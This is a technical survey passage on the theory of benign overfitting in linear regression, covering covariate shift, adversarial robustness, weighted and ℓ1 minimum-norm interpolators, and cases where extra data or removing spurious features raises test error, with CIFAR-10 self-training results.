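All the guarantees so far assume that the average label is a linear function of the inputs. Shamir drops this assumption in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022). The head can have any distribution in a fixed number of dimensions, and the tail has so many dimensions that the tail parts of different samples are nearly perpendicular. In his Gaussian example, d must grow faster than n³.

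The head coefficients of the minimum-norm fit then approach

E[hhᵀ/‖t‖²]⁻¹ E[yh/‖t‖²].

This is weighted least squares, where each sample's weight is one over the squared length of its tail part. The weights come from the built-in penalty: fitting a sample's error through the tail adds little to the penalty when its tail part is long, so that sample has little influence on the head coefficients. If the average label is linear in the head, the weights make no difference in the limit, because the same coefficients are best for every weighting. Otherwise the weights can lead to the wrong coefficients.

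In Shamir's example, the single head feature x₁ is uniform between −a and a, and the label is y = exp(x₁). The tail features are independent Gaussian values scaled so that a sample's squared tail length is close to its label. Dividing yx₁ by the squared tail length leaves roughly x₁, which averages zero, so the fitted head coefficient goes to zero. For a = 1, the best linear predictor has a coefficient of about 1.10 and a mean squared error of 1.41. The minimum-norm fit approaches an error of 1.81, the same as predicting zero everywhere, even though the feature covariance is of a kind that favours benign overfitting.

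The failure occurs only when tail lengths vary with the inputs or labels. If every sample had nearly the same tail length and the tail were independent of the head and the label, the weights would cancel and the fit would approach the best linear predictor, even for a curved relationship. Shamir still argues against expecting benign overfitting in general, because exactly linear relationships are rare in practice.

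He adds an objection that applies even when the linear model is correct. A fit with zero squared error on the training data also has zero error there under absolute error and many other measures. But the best predictor on new data can depend on the measure. When the noise is skewed, the best predictor is the mean label under squared error and the median under absolute error, so the same interpolant can't be near the best for both. Classification is easier because only the sign of the prediction has to be right.

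### New inputs with more variance in the tail

The noise stored in the tail is harmless because new inputs vary little there. A change in the input population can remove that protection. In their work on covariate shift, Mallinar and colleagues multiply the head variances of new inputs by c₁ and the tail variances by c₂. The variance term becomes, up to constants,

σ²(c₁k/n + c₂n/R_k).

In the 0.0001 design, the variance term is σ²(0.1c₁ + 0.001c₂). If the new inputs had 100 times as much variance in every tail direction, it would only roughly double, to 0.2σ². If the new inputs were isotropic, c₂ would be 10,000 and the variance term would be about 10σ², a hundred times its original value. More tail directions give more protection, because c₂ can grow almost as fast as R_k/n before the noise does lasting harm.

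The formula also implies that the same shift can help or hurt, depending on the number of tail directions. Suppose c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0.1. With 100,000 tail directions, the variance term rises from about 0.10σ² to 0.20σ². With the 200 directions of the table's last row, it falls from 0.6σ² to 0.25σ². In simulations with 60 samples and ten head directions, Mallinar and colleagues found that the shift lowered the risk when d was slightly above n and raised it when d was much larger.

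More variance in the tail also increases the out-of-sample error from the signal that the fit misses there, and adding tail directions does not prevent this.

Mallinar and colleagues assume that the covariances of the training and new populations have the same eigenvectors. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* drops this assumption. Its bounds require many tail directions in the training population, but in the new population only the overall size of the tail variance matters, not how it is spread.

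The same paper proves a lower bound for ridge regression when the shift is large. In the training population, a few directions have variance 1 and about √n others have variance of order 1/√n; the new inputs are isotropic. The excess risk of ridge regression is then at least of order 1/√n for every positive λ. Principal component regression, which estimates the high-variance directions and runs least squares on those alone, achieves excess risk of order 1/n if θ* lies in those directions. It fits no noise in the other directions, but it also doesn't fit the training data exactly. Because this example has fewer varying directions than samples, it shows a weakness of ridge regression, not of interpolation.

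### Inputs that an adversary has altered

An adversary can increase the prediction error without changing the population, by making a small change to each input in the worst direction. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, let the adversary add any vector of length at most η to a new input, and compare the resulting prediction with the true value at the original input. After averaging, this adversarial risk lies between R(θ) + η²‖θ‖² and twice that amount. The length of the coefficient vector, which has no direct effect on the ordinary risk, therefore has a large effect on the adversarial risk.

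The stored noise makes that vector long. Hao and Zhang prove that the expected squared length of the minimum-norm fit is at least of order nσ²/S. In the 0.0001 design this is about 10σ², although the noise adds only about 0.1σ² to the ordinary risk. A typical input there has length about 4.5, and a perturbation one-tenth as long, pointing along the stored noise, would add roughly 2σ² to the risk. The adversary can choose that direction, whereas a random new input is nearly perpendicular to it.

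Benign overfitting generally needs S to be small compared with n, so that the fit retains the head signal. The same condition makes nσ²/S large. Hao and Zhang show that when σ² is much larger than S/n, the ordinary excess risk of the minimum-norm fit goes to zero while its adversarial risk grows without bound for any fixed η. This happens even if θ* is short and therefore robust. Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is never longer than θ*, so the fragility comes from fitting noise.

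A larger ridge penalty λ shortens the coefficient vector. But Hao and Zhang prove that when the variances and the true coefficients both decay slowly and the noise is not too strong, no λ > 0 gives both a bounded adversarial risk and an ordinary risk that falls as fast as the minimum-norm fit's. If the variances or the coefficients decay quickly, a model that keeps only the most important directions can achieve both, though choosing how many to keep requires knowing Σ.

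Classifiers can sometimes avoid this conflict. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that linear classifiers trained on adversarially perturbed inputs from two noisy clusters can fit noisy labels and still have near-optimal ordinary and adversarial risk, provided the perturbations are moderate. Adversarial training uses a different selection rule from minimum norm, and a perturbation changes a classifier's prediction only if it pushes the input across the decision boundary.

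## Theory of other rules for choosing an exact fit

The minimum-norm rule sets the nullspace part v of the fit to zero. Every other rule returns X⁺y + v for some v that usually depends on the labels. A good choice of v recovers some of the missing signal or moves the fitted noise to directions in which new inputs vary little, while a bad choice increases the error from both the missing signal and the fitted noise.

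### Weighted norms

The simplest alternative keeps a quadratic norm but makes some directions cheaper than others. Take a positive definite matrix P and choose the interpolant that minimises θᵀP⁻¹θ. Writing θ = P^(1/2)u turns this into the ordinary minimum-norm problem for u, with XP^(1/2) in place of X. Converting the solution back gives

θ_P = PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y.

When P is the identity, this is X⁺y. If P is diagonal, a large entry puts a small penalty on the corresponding coefficient, so the fit uses that coefficient more.

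In the earlier example of four aliased waves, the coefficients of an exact fit must add up to 1. Muthukumar and colleagues show that a weighted rule divides this total in proportion to the entries of P. If P has entry 1 for the true frequency (3) and 0.1 for each of the other three frequencies, the true wave keeps 1/1.3, or 77%, of its coefficient. The excess risk without noise then falls from 0.75 to 0.07.

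That improvement has two drawbacks. The fit now spreads noise less evenly, so if every group of aliases has the same weights, the contribution of noise rises from 0.25σ² to 0.61σ². And if the true frequency is 13 instead of 3, the excess risk is 1.46, worse than predicting zero. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to guessing where the signal lies before seeing the labels.

### The best weights for noise and for signal

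Suppose first that the labels are pure noise, so θ* = 0. The best choice is then P = Σ⁻¹, which makes a coefficient cheap when its feature varies little in new inputs. The fit becomes

a = Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹ε,

which is the ideal interpolator for θ* = 0, so no exact fit has lower risk.

Suppose there is no noise and θ* is drawn at random with mean zero and covariance C. The best choice is then P = C. For Gaussian draws, CXᵀ(XCXᵀ)⁻¹y is the posterior mean of θ*, which has the lowest expected squared error in every direction, so the best P doesn't depend on the feature covariance Σ. If the entries of θ* are independent with equal variances, C is a multiple of the identity and the minimum-norm fit is best, however unequal the feature variances are.

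These two answers conflict unless C is proportional to Σ⁻¹. In the earlier example with one training input (1, 1), feature variances 4 and 1, and true coefficients (1, 1), the minimum-norm rule returns (0.5y, 0.5y), which recovers the signal exactly and has an average excess risk of 1.25σ². Weighting by Σ⁻¹ returns (0.2y, 0.8y). This reduces the noise contribution to 0.8σ², but it splits the signal 20 to 80 instead of equally, and the resulting bias adds 1.8 to the risk. The Σ⁻¹ rule therefore has lower risk only if σ² exceeds 4.

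### The best compromise

Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, describe earlier work in which Amari and colleagues minimised the limiting bias and the limiting variance separately. Amari and colleagues found that Σ⁻¹ gives the lowest variance among weighted-norm fits, but they did not find the rule with the lowest total risk. Oravkin and Rebeschini derive that rule for exact fits that are linear in the labels. It has two steps:

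m = CXᵀ(XCXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹y,

θ_lin = m + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xm).

The first step estimates the signal and leaves some training error. When C is a multiple of the identity, this step is ridge regression with the best penalty. The second step fits the remaining error in the way that is best for pure noise. If θ* and the noise are Gaussian, m is the posterior mean, and θ_lin has the lowest average risk of any exact fit, linear or not, that doesn't use θ* or ε.

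A single weighted norm can come close to this. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, find the best one for a diagonal Σ and independent Gaussian coefficients, each with variance r²/d. Up to an irrelevant overall scale, it is

P = (r²/d) I + (σ²/(d − n)) Σ⁻¹.

The first term is the covariance of θ*, and the second is the best weighting for noise. The second term dominates as σ² grows. When d is much larger than n, XΣ⁻¹Xᵀ is close to d times the identity, so this rule is nearly the same as the two-step rule.

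Oravkin and Rebeschini show how much the choice can matter using an example with twice as many features as samples. Half the features have one variance and half have another. The table gives limiting excess risks for r² = σ² = 1.

| Variances of the two halves | Minimum norm | Weighted by Σ⁻¹ | Best weighted norm | Predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 50 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
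| 10,000 and 1 | 100 | 2,501 | 87 | 5,000 |

In the second row, the minimum-norm fit does very badly because there are exactly as many high-variance features as samples. It is almost a regression with n samples and n features, where the risk peaks, and its risk grows without limit as the smaller variance goes to zero. In the third row, the Σ⁻¹ rule moves the signal out of the high-variance features, where any coefficient error adds a lot to the risk. The best weighted norm avoids both problems, although in the first two rows even the best exact fit is worse than predicting zero.

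All of these weights depend on Σ, which the training data determine only partly. Replacing Σ with the sample covariance plus a small multiple of the identity leads back to X⁺y, because the steps of the preconditioned gradient descent then stay in the row space. Oravkin and Rebeschini instead used the graphical lasso, a covariance estimator that assumes most pairs of features are unrelated once the others are known, and chose the signal-to-noise ratio by cross-validation. The resulting fit performed almost identically to the one that used the true Σ. In the two unequal examples of the table, Σ is diagonal, which suits this estimator well.

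### The minimum-ℓ1 fit and sparse signals

Basis pursuit chooses the interpolant with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This interpolant generally has exactly n non-zero coefficients. With a single training input (1, 0.5) and label 2, it is (2, 0), while the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit is (1.6, 0.8).

The minimum-ℓ1 rule suits a sparse θ*, one with few non-zero entries. If the labels have no noise and the non-zero entries are few enough, the minimum-ℓ1 fit equals θ* exactly, even when d is much larger than n. With isotropic features, the minimum-norm fit never recovers θ* exactly, because it shrinks each coefficient to n/d of its true value on average.

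With noisy labels, sparsity is a disadvantage because a sparse fit has to reproduce the noise with only n coefficients, whereas the minimum-norm fit spreads it over all d. Muthukumar and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on excess risk. The noise vector has squared length of about nσ². With high probability, for every choice of n columns from a Gaussian design matrix, coefficients of squared length L produce labels of squared length at most of order L·n ln(d/n). Fitting the noise therefore requires L to be at least of order σ²/ln(d/n), and L is the excess risk when θ* = 0. The bound covers every rule whose n largest coefficients always reproduce a fixed share of the labels. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time, is such a rule if it runs until the fit is exact.

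For several years the best upper bounds were of order σ², and Chinot and colleagues conjectured that the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ1 fit does not vanish. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, disproved the conjecture. They show that with high probability

R = σ²/ln(d/n), up to a relative error of order 1/√ln(d/n).

The theorem requires isotropic Gaussian features and Gaussian noise. The number of features d must be at least of order n(ln n)² and at most exponential in n^(1/5), and the number of non-zero entries in θ* must be at most of order n/(ln(d/n))⁵. Those entries can be any size, because the fit recovers them almost completely.

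The risk does go to zero, but very slowly, if d grows like a power of n with exponent greater than one. With 1,000 samples, raising d from 100,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the risk from about 0.22σ² to 0.14σ². Over the same range, the contribution of noise to the risk of the minimum-norm fit falls from 0.010σ² to 0.001σ².

Wang and colleagues compared the two rules in simulations with 400 samples, 20,000 isotropic features and a single non-zero coefficient equal to 1. The error of the minimum-ℓ1 fit rose in proportion to the noise variance, as the theorem predicts, while that of the minimum-norm fit hardly changed. The formulas give an error of 0.26σ² for the minimum-ℓ1 fit and 0.98 + 0.02σ² for the minimum-norm fit, so the minimum-ℓ1 fit is better until σ² reaches about 4. At n = 400 and σ² = 1, simulations with log-normal and ±1 features also followed the σ²/ln(d/n) curve, although the theorem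 covers only Gaussian features.

When feature variances are unequal, the minimum-norm fit can have much lower risk than the minimum-ℓ1 fit. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) gives a lower bound on the excess risk of any exact fit with s non-zero coefficients, which must fit noise of squared length nσ² using only those s coefficients. In the paper's example, d = n², five directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 1/n². With σ² = ‖θ*‖² = 1, the excess risk is at most of order 1/n for the minimum-norm fit and at least of order 1/(ln n)² for the minimum-ℓ1 fit. If σ² and ‖θ*‖² both grow as (ln n)², the minimum-norm fit's excess risk still goes to zero, but the minimum-ℓ1 fit's stays above a positive constant.

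### Several descents at a fixed ratio

When d/n stays fixed at γ, Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum l1-norm interpolators*, obtain the exact limiting risk for isotropic Gaussian features. Let U be √d times a randomly chosen true coefficient, so that the average of U² is r², and let T = R + σ² be the total squared error on new data. The formula uses a noisy copy of U,

Q = U + √(γT) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Each scaled coefficient of the fit behaves like Q after soft thresholding, which moves Q towards zero by a fixed amount t and sets it to zero if |Q| < t. Two equations determine t and T:

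P(|Q| > t) = 1/γ and T = σ² + E[(S(Q) − U)²].

Here S(Q) is the thresholded value. The first equation requires n of the d coefficients to be non-zero. The second is a consistency condition, since the total error T also determines the amount of noise in Q.

Li and Wei then let γ grow while holding fixed the share of non-zero true coefficients and the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ². The risk falls just after the peak at γ = 1 and also when γ is very large, where it approaches the risk of predicting zero. If the share of non-zero coefficients is below some threshold, the risk rises in between. The minimum-norm fit has only one descent beyond γ = 1. In a simulation with 100 samples, 1% of the true coefficients non-zero and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the extra descent was clearly visible.

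A likely reason for the rise is that the number of non-zero coefficients grows with d while n stays fixed. The fit can recover them at moderate γ, but at larger γ there are too many, and it begins to treat signal as noise. Each γ is a different learning problem, as in the earlier risk curves for fixed r².

### A two-step hybrid

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid the conflict between finding a sparse signal and spreading noise by using a different method for each. Their hybrid rule first computes an estimate θ̂₁ that need not fit the data exactly. It then fits the remaining errors with the minimum-norm rule and adds the result:

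θ̂₁ + X⁺(y − Xθ̂₁) = X⁺y + Πθ̂₁.

On the right-hand side, the hybrid's nullspace part comes from the sparse estimate θ̂₁. For isotropic features, the hybrid's excess risk is ‖X⁺ε‖² + ‖Π(θ̂₁ − θ*)‖². A good sparse estimate supplies most of the signal in the nullspace without adding much noise.

With k non-zero true coefficients, Gaussian features, d > 4n and a first step that achieves the best possible rate, the excess risk is at most of order

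σ² k ln(d/k)/n + σ² n/d.

No estimator can improve the order of the first term for every sparse signal, and no exact fit can improve the order of the second. For 1,000 samples, 100,000 features and ten non-zero coefficients, the two terms are 0.09σ² and 0.01σ², ignoring constant factors. Some methods for the first step require the value of σ² or k. The square-root lasso, a sparse regression method whose penalty does not depend on the noise level, requires neither and gives the first term a rate of k ln(d)/n.

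This result shows what exact fits can achieve, but it is a weak argument for using them. Once the first step has found the signal, the second step adds fitted noise, and its only benefit is a training error of zero.

### The best separable convex rule

Varma and Hassibi look for the best rule among all those that minimise a sum ψ(θ₁) + … + ψ(θ_d) over the exact fits, where ψ is convex and may differ between features with different variances. This family is much larger than the weighted norms. Setting ψ(θ) = θ² gives the minimum-norm fit, and ψ(θ) = |θ| gives the minimum-ℓ1 fit. The family excludes the hybrid rule, whose second step depends on an estimate from the same data. They assume Gaussian features with a diagonal Σ, Gaussian noise, and n and d growing together at a fixed γ > 1.

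For isotropic features, each scaled coefficient of the fit again behaves like a function of Q = U + √(γT) Z, and ψ determines the function. For the minimum-norm rule, the function multiplies Q by 1/γ. The consistency condition then reads

T = σ² + r²(1 − 1/γ)² + T/γ,

and solving for R = T − σ² gives r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), the formula from the earlier section.

The lower bound on risk depends on the Fisher information of Q. If Q has density p, this is I(Q) = E[(p′(Q)/p(Q))²]. It is large when the density has steep slopes, and for a Gaussian it equals one over the variance. Varma and Hassibi prove that no rule in the family has a limiting total error below the solution T of

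T = σ²/(γ − 1) + (γ − 1)/(γ² I(Q)).

Because Q itself depends on T, this usually needs a numerical solution. When U has a smooth density of its own, there is a simpler and slightly weaker bound:

R ≥ σ²/(γ − 1) + (1 − 1/γ)/I(U).

The first term is the extra risk from interpolating at a fixed ratio. The second bounds the error from missing signal. If U is Gaussian, I(U) = 1/r², and the right-hand side equals the minimum-norm risk. The minimum-norm fit is therefore the best rule in the family for Gaussian coefficients and isotropic features, at every noise level. All other distributions with the same variance have more Fisher information, so a better rule may exist for them.

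Under one condition, Varma and Hassibi also construct the rule that attains the bound. For isotropic features and scaled coefficients it is

ψ(x) = max over u of { −ln p(u) − (x − u)²/(2c) }, with c = (1 − 1/γ)/I(Q),

where p is the density of Q at the optimal T. The condition is that ln p is concave, which makes ψ convex. This always holds when the density of U has a concave logarithm. It can hold for other signals too if the Gaussian term in Q is large enough to smooth them out. Using the rule requires the distribution of the true coefficients and the noise level, and with unequal variances it also requires Σ.

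### Three signals at two noise levels

Varma and Hassibi solved their equations for three kinds of signal, each with r² = 1, at noise standard deviations σ = 0.3 and 0.7. The resulting curves are theoretical limits.

In the first signal, each true coefficient is Gaussian with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise, and the features are isotropic. Once n reaches about 0.6d, the minimum-ℓ1 fit recovers such a signal exactly if there is no noise, but no interpolant can recover it exactly from noisy data. Solving Li and Wei's equations for this signal gives the excess risks below. Predicting zero has a risk of 1.

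| γ | Minimum ℓ1, σ = 0.3 | Minimum norm, σ = 0.3 | Minimum ℓ1, σ = 0.7 | Minimum norm, σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| 3.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.26 | 0.91 |

At the lower noise level, the minimum-ℓ1 fit does better at the two smaller ratios and worse at the largest, where there are about as many non-zero coefficients as samples. At the higher noise level, it does much worse at every ratio in the table, and worse than predicting zero. Only the noise level differs between the two cases, so the signal is equally sparse in both.

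At γ = 2 and σ = 0.3, the lower bound on the risk of any separable convex rule is about 0.42, and neither standard rule is close to it. At σ = 0.7, the bound is about 0.95, and the minimum-norm fit almost reaches it with a risk of 0.99. Accordingly, the optimal ψ looks like a rounded absolute value at low noise and approaches the square as the noise grows.

The second signal has coefficients of +1 or −1 with equal probability (in scaled units), again with isotropic features. The matching structured rule minimises the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute coefficient. Varma and Hassibi analyse this norm separately because it is not a sum over coefficients. Without noise, the rule recovers the signal exactly once n exceeds d/2. With noise, it does worse than both the minimum-norm fit and the fit with the smallest sum of cubed absolute coefficients, even at σ = 0.3, and the gap is wider at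 σ = 0.7. At low noise, the optimal ψ is nearly flat around zero and rises steeply near 1, so it discourages large coefficients without forcing many of them to the same maximum.

The third signal is Gaussian. The minimum-norm fit is already optimal for isotropic features, so Varma and Hassibi gave 30% of the features variance 4 and the rest variance 0.1. At γ = 2 and σ = 0.3, the minimum-norm fit has an excess risk of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the best rule. At σ = 0.7, the excess risks are 1.11 and 0.83. The best rule improves on the minimum-norm fit by using the feature variances, which helps most when the noise is strong because the best weights then move towards Σ⁻¹.

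### General norms under Gaussian features

Most norms have no closed-form fit and are not sums over coefficients. July 2026 results in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* cover some of these norms when the features are isotropic Gaussian. The results apply to norms whose unit ball is in isotropic position, meaning that a point drawn uniformly from the ball has covariance proportional to the identity. The ℓp norms meet this condition, but a weighted Euclidean norm with unequal weights does not, because its unit ball is a stretched ellipsoid.

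The main theorem bounds how much the fit shrinks the signal. Shrinking the signal by a fraction t frees some of the norm for fitting noise, but the lost signal becomes extra noise to fit. The shrinkage is at most of the order of the largest t for which the freed norm is still roughly enough to fit this extra noise. The theorem assumes that the norm of θ* is comparable to its Euclidean length, that noise is harder to fit than signal, and that the part of the fit perpendicular to θ* is rarely much larger than its typical size. The last assumption holds for ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2.

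Besides shrinkage, the risk includes bias perpendicular to θ* and variance. Bounding this bias requires more information about the shape of the norm, and the theorem gives no general bound on the variance. For the ℓ1 norm, however, the paper recovers the full rate of σ²/ln(d/n) found by Wang and colleagues, using the geometry of random polytopes instead of their comparison with a simpler Gaussian problem. So far, the theory for general norms explains shrinkage better than variance.

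### When structure is worth its cost in noise

A structured rule can tolerate more noise when the signal has more structure. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, one coefficient out of 20,000 was non-zero, and the formulas give the minimum-ℓ1 fit a lower risk than the minimum-norm fit until the noise variance is about four times the signal's. With 30% of the coefficients non-zero and γ = 2, the minimum-ℓ1 fit has the higher risk even when the noise variance is half the signal's. The minimum-ℓ1 rule finds a very sparse signal easily and the minimum-norm rule cannot recover it, so ℓ1 has a large advantage to offset the harm it does by concentrating noise in n coefficients. Its advantage is smaller when the signal is only moderately sparse, and the same harm can cancel it.

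Weights based on Σ behave differently because Σ describes the new inputs, not θ*. They reduce the harm from noise but can assign the signal to the wrong coefficients, so they help more when the noise is stronger.

Much of this conflict comes from requiring an exact fit. The lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared error and leaves some training error, achieves the best possible rates for sparse signals with noisy labels. It can use the sparsity of θ* because the few coefficients that fit the signal don't also have to reproduce the noise.

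## Constructed cases in which more correct data raises the test error

More samples shrink the nullspace, but when labels are noisy they can still raise the risk by bringing n closer to d. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) constructed cases in which adding samples raises the risk of the minimum-norm fit even when every label is exactly right.

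### An extra sample that makes the fit worse

Suppose there are three features and a single training input, (0, 0, 1). It determines the third coefficient and leaves the first two free, so the minimum-norm fit sets those two to zero. Let their true values be 1 and 0, and let the features be uncorrelated, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The fit is wrong only in the first coefficient, so its excess risk is 1.

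Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, forces the first two coefficients to sum to 1, and the minimum-norm choice is (½, ½). The error in the first coefficient falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. Because the risk weights squared errors in the second coefficient four times as heavily, the excess risk is ¼ + 4 × ¼ = 1.25.

For general true values θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, and variances s₁ and s₂, Raghunathan and colleagues show that the extra sample raises the risk exactly when

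s₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > s₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

With true values (1, 0), the second variance must therefore be more than three times the first. The harm also disappears with enough data, because a third independent input would determine all three coefficients and bring the risk to zero.

### Two nested nullspaces

Let Π be the projection onto the nullspace of the original inputs, and Π′ the projection onto the nullspace of the original and extra inputs together. The second nullspace lies inside the first, because a vector that changes no prediction on the larger data set changes none on the smaller one. The missing signal therefore splits into two perpendicular parts:

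Πθ* = g + h, with h = Π′θ*.

The extra data reveal g, while h stays hidden. Without noise, the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit comes only from missing signal, so it is (g + h)ᵀΣ(g + h) before the addition and hᵀΣh after it. The theorem of Raghunathan and colleagues gives the difference:

risk before − risk after = gᵀΣg + 2gᵀΣh.

The first term measures the benefit of learning g and is never negative. The second, the cross term, is negative when the errors from g and h tend to cancel on new inputs, and learning g alone removes that cancellation. In the example, g = (½, ½) and h = (½, −½) cancel in the second coefficient. The benefit is 1.25 and the cross term is −1.5, so the risk rises by 0.25.

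Several conditions rule out such an increase:

- If the features are isotropic, gᵀΣh = gᵀh = 0.
- If the combined inputs span the whole space, h = 0 and the fit recovers θ* exactly.
- If there is one extra input and its component in the old nullspace is an eigenvector of Σ, the cross term is again zero.
- If Πθ* is an eigenvector of Σ and the largest feature variance is at most twice the smallest, no single extra input can raise the risk.

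The factor of two in the last condition can't be relaxed. With true values (1, 0) and variances 1 and 2.5, adding (1, 1, 0) lowers the risk to 0.875, but adding (1, 2, 0) instead gives the coefficients (0.2, 0.4) and raises the risk to 1.04.

Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that test error can increase a lot only if θ* is much longer than the original fit. Without noise, the difference in squared length is ‖Πθ*‖², so θ* must have a large component in the nullspace of the original data.

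### Staircases and sparse fits

The same effect occurs in curve fitting. Suppose the true function is a staircase that rounds each input down to a whole number, and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The cubic spline that bends least fits these points with a straight line, which is slightly wrong between whole numbers but follows the staircase upwards far beyond the data. Adding the correct point (4.5, 4) bends the end of the curve, so it extrapolates in a different direction and its error on higher stairs becomes large.

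Minimising the bending means minimising a weighted norm, so the theorem applies after a change of variables. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a version where the extra data cover a short interval on each sampled stair and most training inputs fall on the lower half of the staircase. They prove that the ratio of the error with the extra data to the error without it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of stairs, while the error of the original fit goes to zero.

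An extra correct sample can also raise the risk of the minimum-ℓ1 fit. Let the true coefficients be (1, 1, 1), and suppose only three inputs occur: (1.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1.5) and (1.5, 0, 1), all with label 2.5. The minimum-ℓ1 fit to the first input alone is (1.67, 0, 0), which predicts the third input's label correctly but predicts 0 for the second. Adding the second input to the training data changes the fit to (0, 2.5, 0), which predicts 0 for the third. The risk therefore rises if the third input is more common than the second.

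### Using unlabelled inputs to choose the fit

The trouble comes from minimising a length that ignores how much each error costs. Unlabelled inputs can correct this because estimating Σ requires no labels. Robust self-training, a method that others had introduced to protect networks against altered inputs, uses a first model to label extra inputs and then trains a second model on everything. For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a version that chooses, among all exact fits to the original and extra data, the θ that minimises

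(θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂),

where θ̂ is the fit to the original data. This is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new inputs. In the three-feature example, it means minimising θ₁² + 4θ₂² subject to θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The solution is (0.8, 0.2), with an excess risk of 0.04 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.2.

Without label noise and with Σ known, the new fit never has higher risk than θ̂. The true coefficients θ* fit all the data exactly, and the new fit is the point nearest to θ̂ in the flat set of such exact fits, with distances measured by Σ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the risk of θ̂ equals the squared distance between the two fits plus the risk of the new one. In the example, the risk of θ̂ is 1, the squared distance is 0.8 and the risk of the new fit is 0.2. The argument fails with noisy labels because θ* is no longer in the set.

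The guarantee compares the new fit only with the original one. The new fit can be worse than the minimum-norm fit to all the data, as the right-hand column shows.

| Rule | Excess risk if the true values are (1, 0) | Excess risk if the true values are (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm, original data | 1 | 5 |
| Minimum norm, with the extra sample | 1.25 | 0 |
| Robust self-training | 0.2 | 1.8 |

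### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

The linear theory was meant to explain why adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary images. This training uses images altered to fool the network, but the alterations are too small to change the correct label. In their 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. They used 500,000 additional unlabelled images for self-training.

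| Training method | Unlabelled images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training recovered about half of the ordinary accuracy that adversarial training had lost. With a smaller network and changes of at most 2/255, it recovered all of the lost accuracy. Ordinary accuracy was 94.6% with standard training, 92.7% with adversarial training and 95.2% with robust self-training. When the changes were rotations and shifts, adversarial training did not lower ordinary accuracy, and robust self-training still raised it from 95.0% to 95.8%.

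Raghunathan and colleagues also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, averaging two runs at each size, and found that the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. This fits the linear account, in which the harm disappears once the data span the space. It counts against explanations in which ordinary and robust accuracy conflict even with unlimited data.

The experiments are weaker evidence that the nullspace mechanism operates in networks. A network learns its features, and nobody measured which undetermined directions the altered images changed. The linear guarantee also did not carry over at 8/255, where robust self-training stayed 3.4 points below standard training. Part of robust self-training's gain over adversarial training may come from having more images, which also helped standard self-training.

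### Removing a spurious feature

Removing a feature can raise the test error, just as adding a sample can. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies spurious features, which correlate with the label but do not determine it, such as a word for a social group in a comment that a model has to classify as toxic or not. Removing such a feature can reduce accuracy even if the remaining "core" features determine the label completely.

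In their linear model, the label is θ*ᵀx without noise, and the spurious feature is β*ᵀx, another weighted sum of the core features x. It therefore adds no information. But it gives the minimum-norm rule a cheap way to change many core coefficients at once, so including it is equivalent to using a weighted norm with P = I + β*β*ᵀ. The fit gives the spurious feature the weight

w = β*ᵀ(I − Π)θ* / (1 + β*ᵀ(I − Π)β*),

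where Π refers to the core inputs. Rewritten in terms of the core features alone, the fit is X⁺y + wΠβ*. The spurious feature thus supplies a nullspace component, wΠβ*, and removing it sets that component to zero. By the earlier risk formula, removal raises the error exactly when

w² β*ᵀΠΣΠβ* < 2w β*ᵀΠΣΠθ*.

The feature helps if its relationship to the label in the unseen directions has the same sign as in the training data and w is not too large.

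In one of their examples, θ* = (2, 2, 2), β* = (1, 2, −2) and the only training input is (1, 0, 0). Without the spurious feature, the fit is (2, 0, 0). With it, the spurious feature gets weight w = 1 and the equivalent core coefficients are (2, 2, −2), which are correct for the second feature but further from the true value than zero for the third. If the features are uncorrelated in two groups of people, removing the spurious feature raises the risk from 16 to 20 in a group where the second and third features have variances 4 and 1, and lowers it from 64 to 20 in a group where the variances are 1 and 4.

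Balancing the training data does not determine whether removing a spurious feature helps. Khani and Liang prove that, with at least four core features and fewer samples than features, removal can help or hurt for the same values of the label and the spurious feature, depending on the core inputs. The exception is when the label and the spurious feature are proportional. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another, from ⅔ to 1 in one example.

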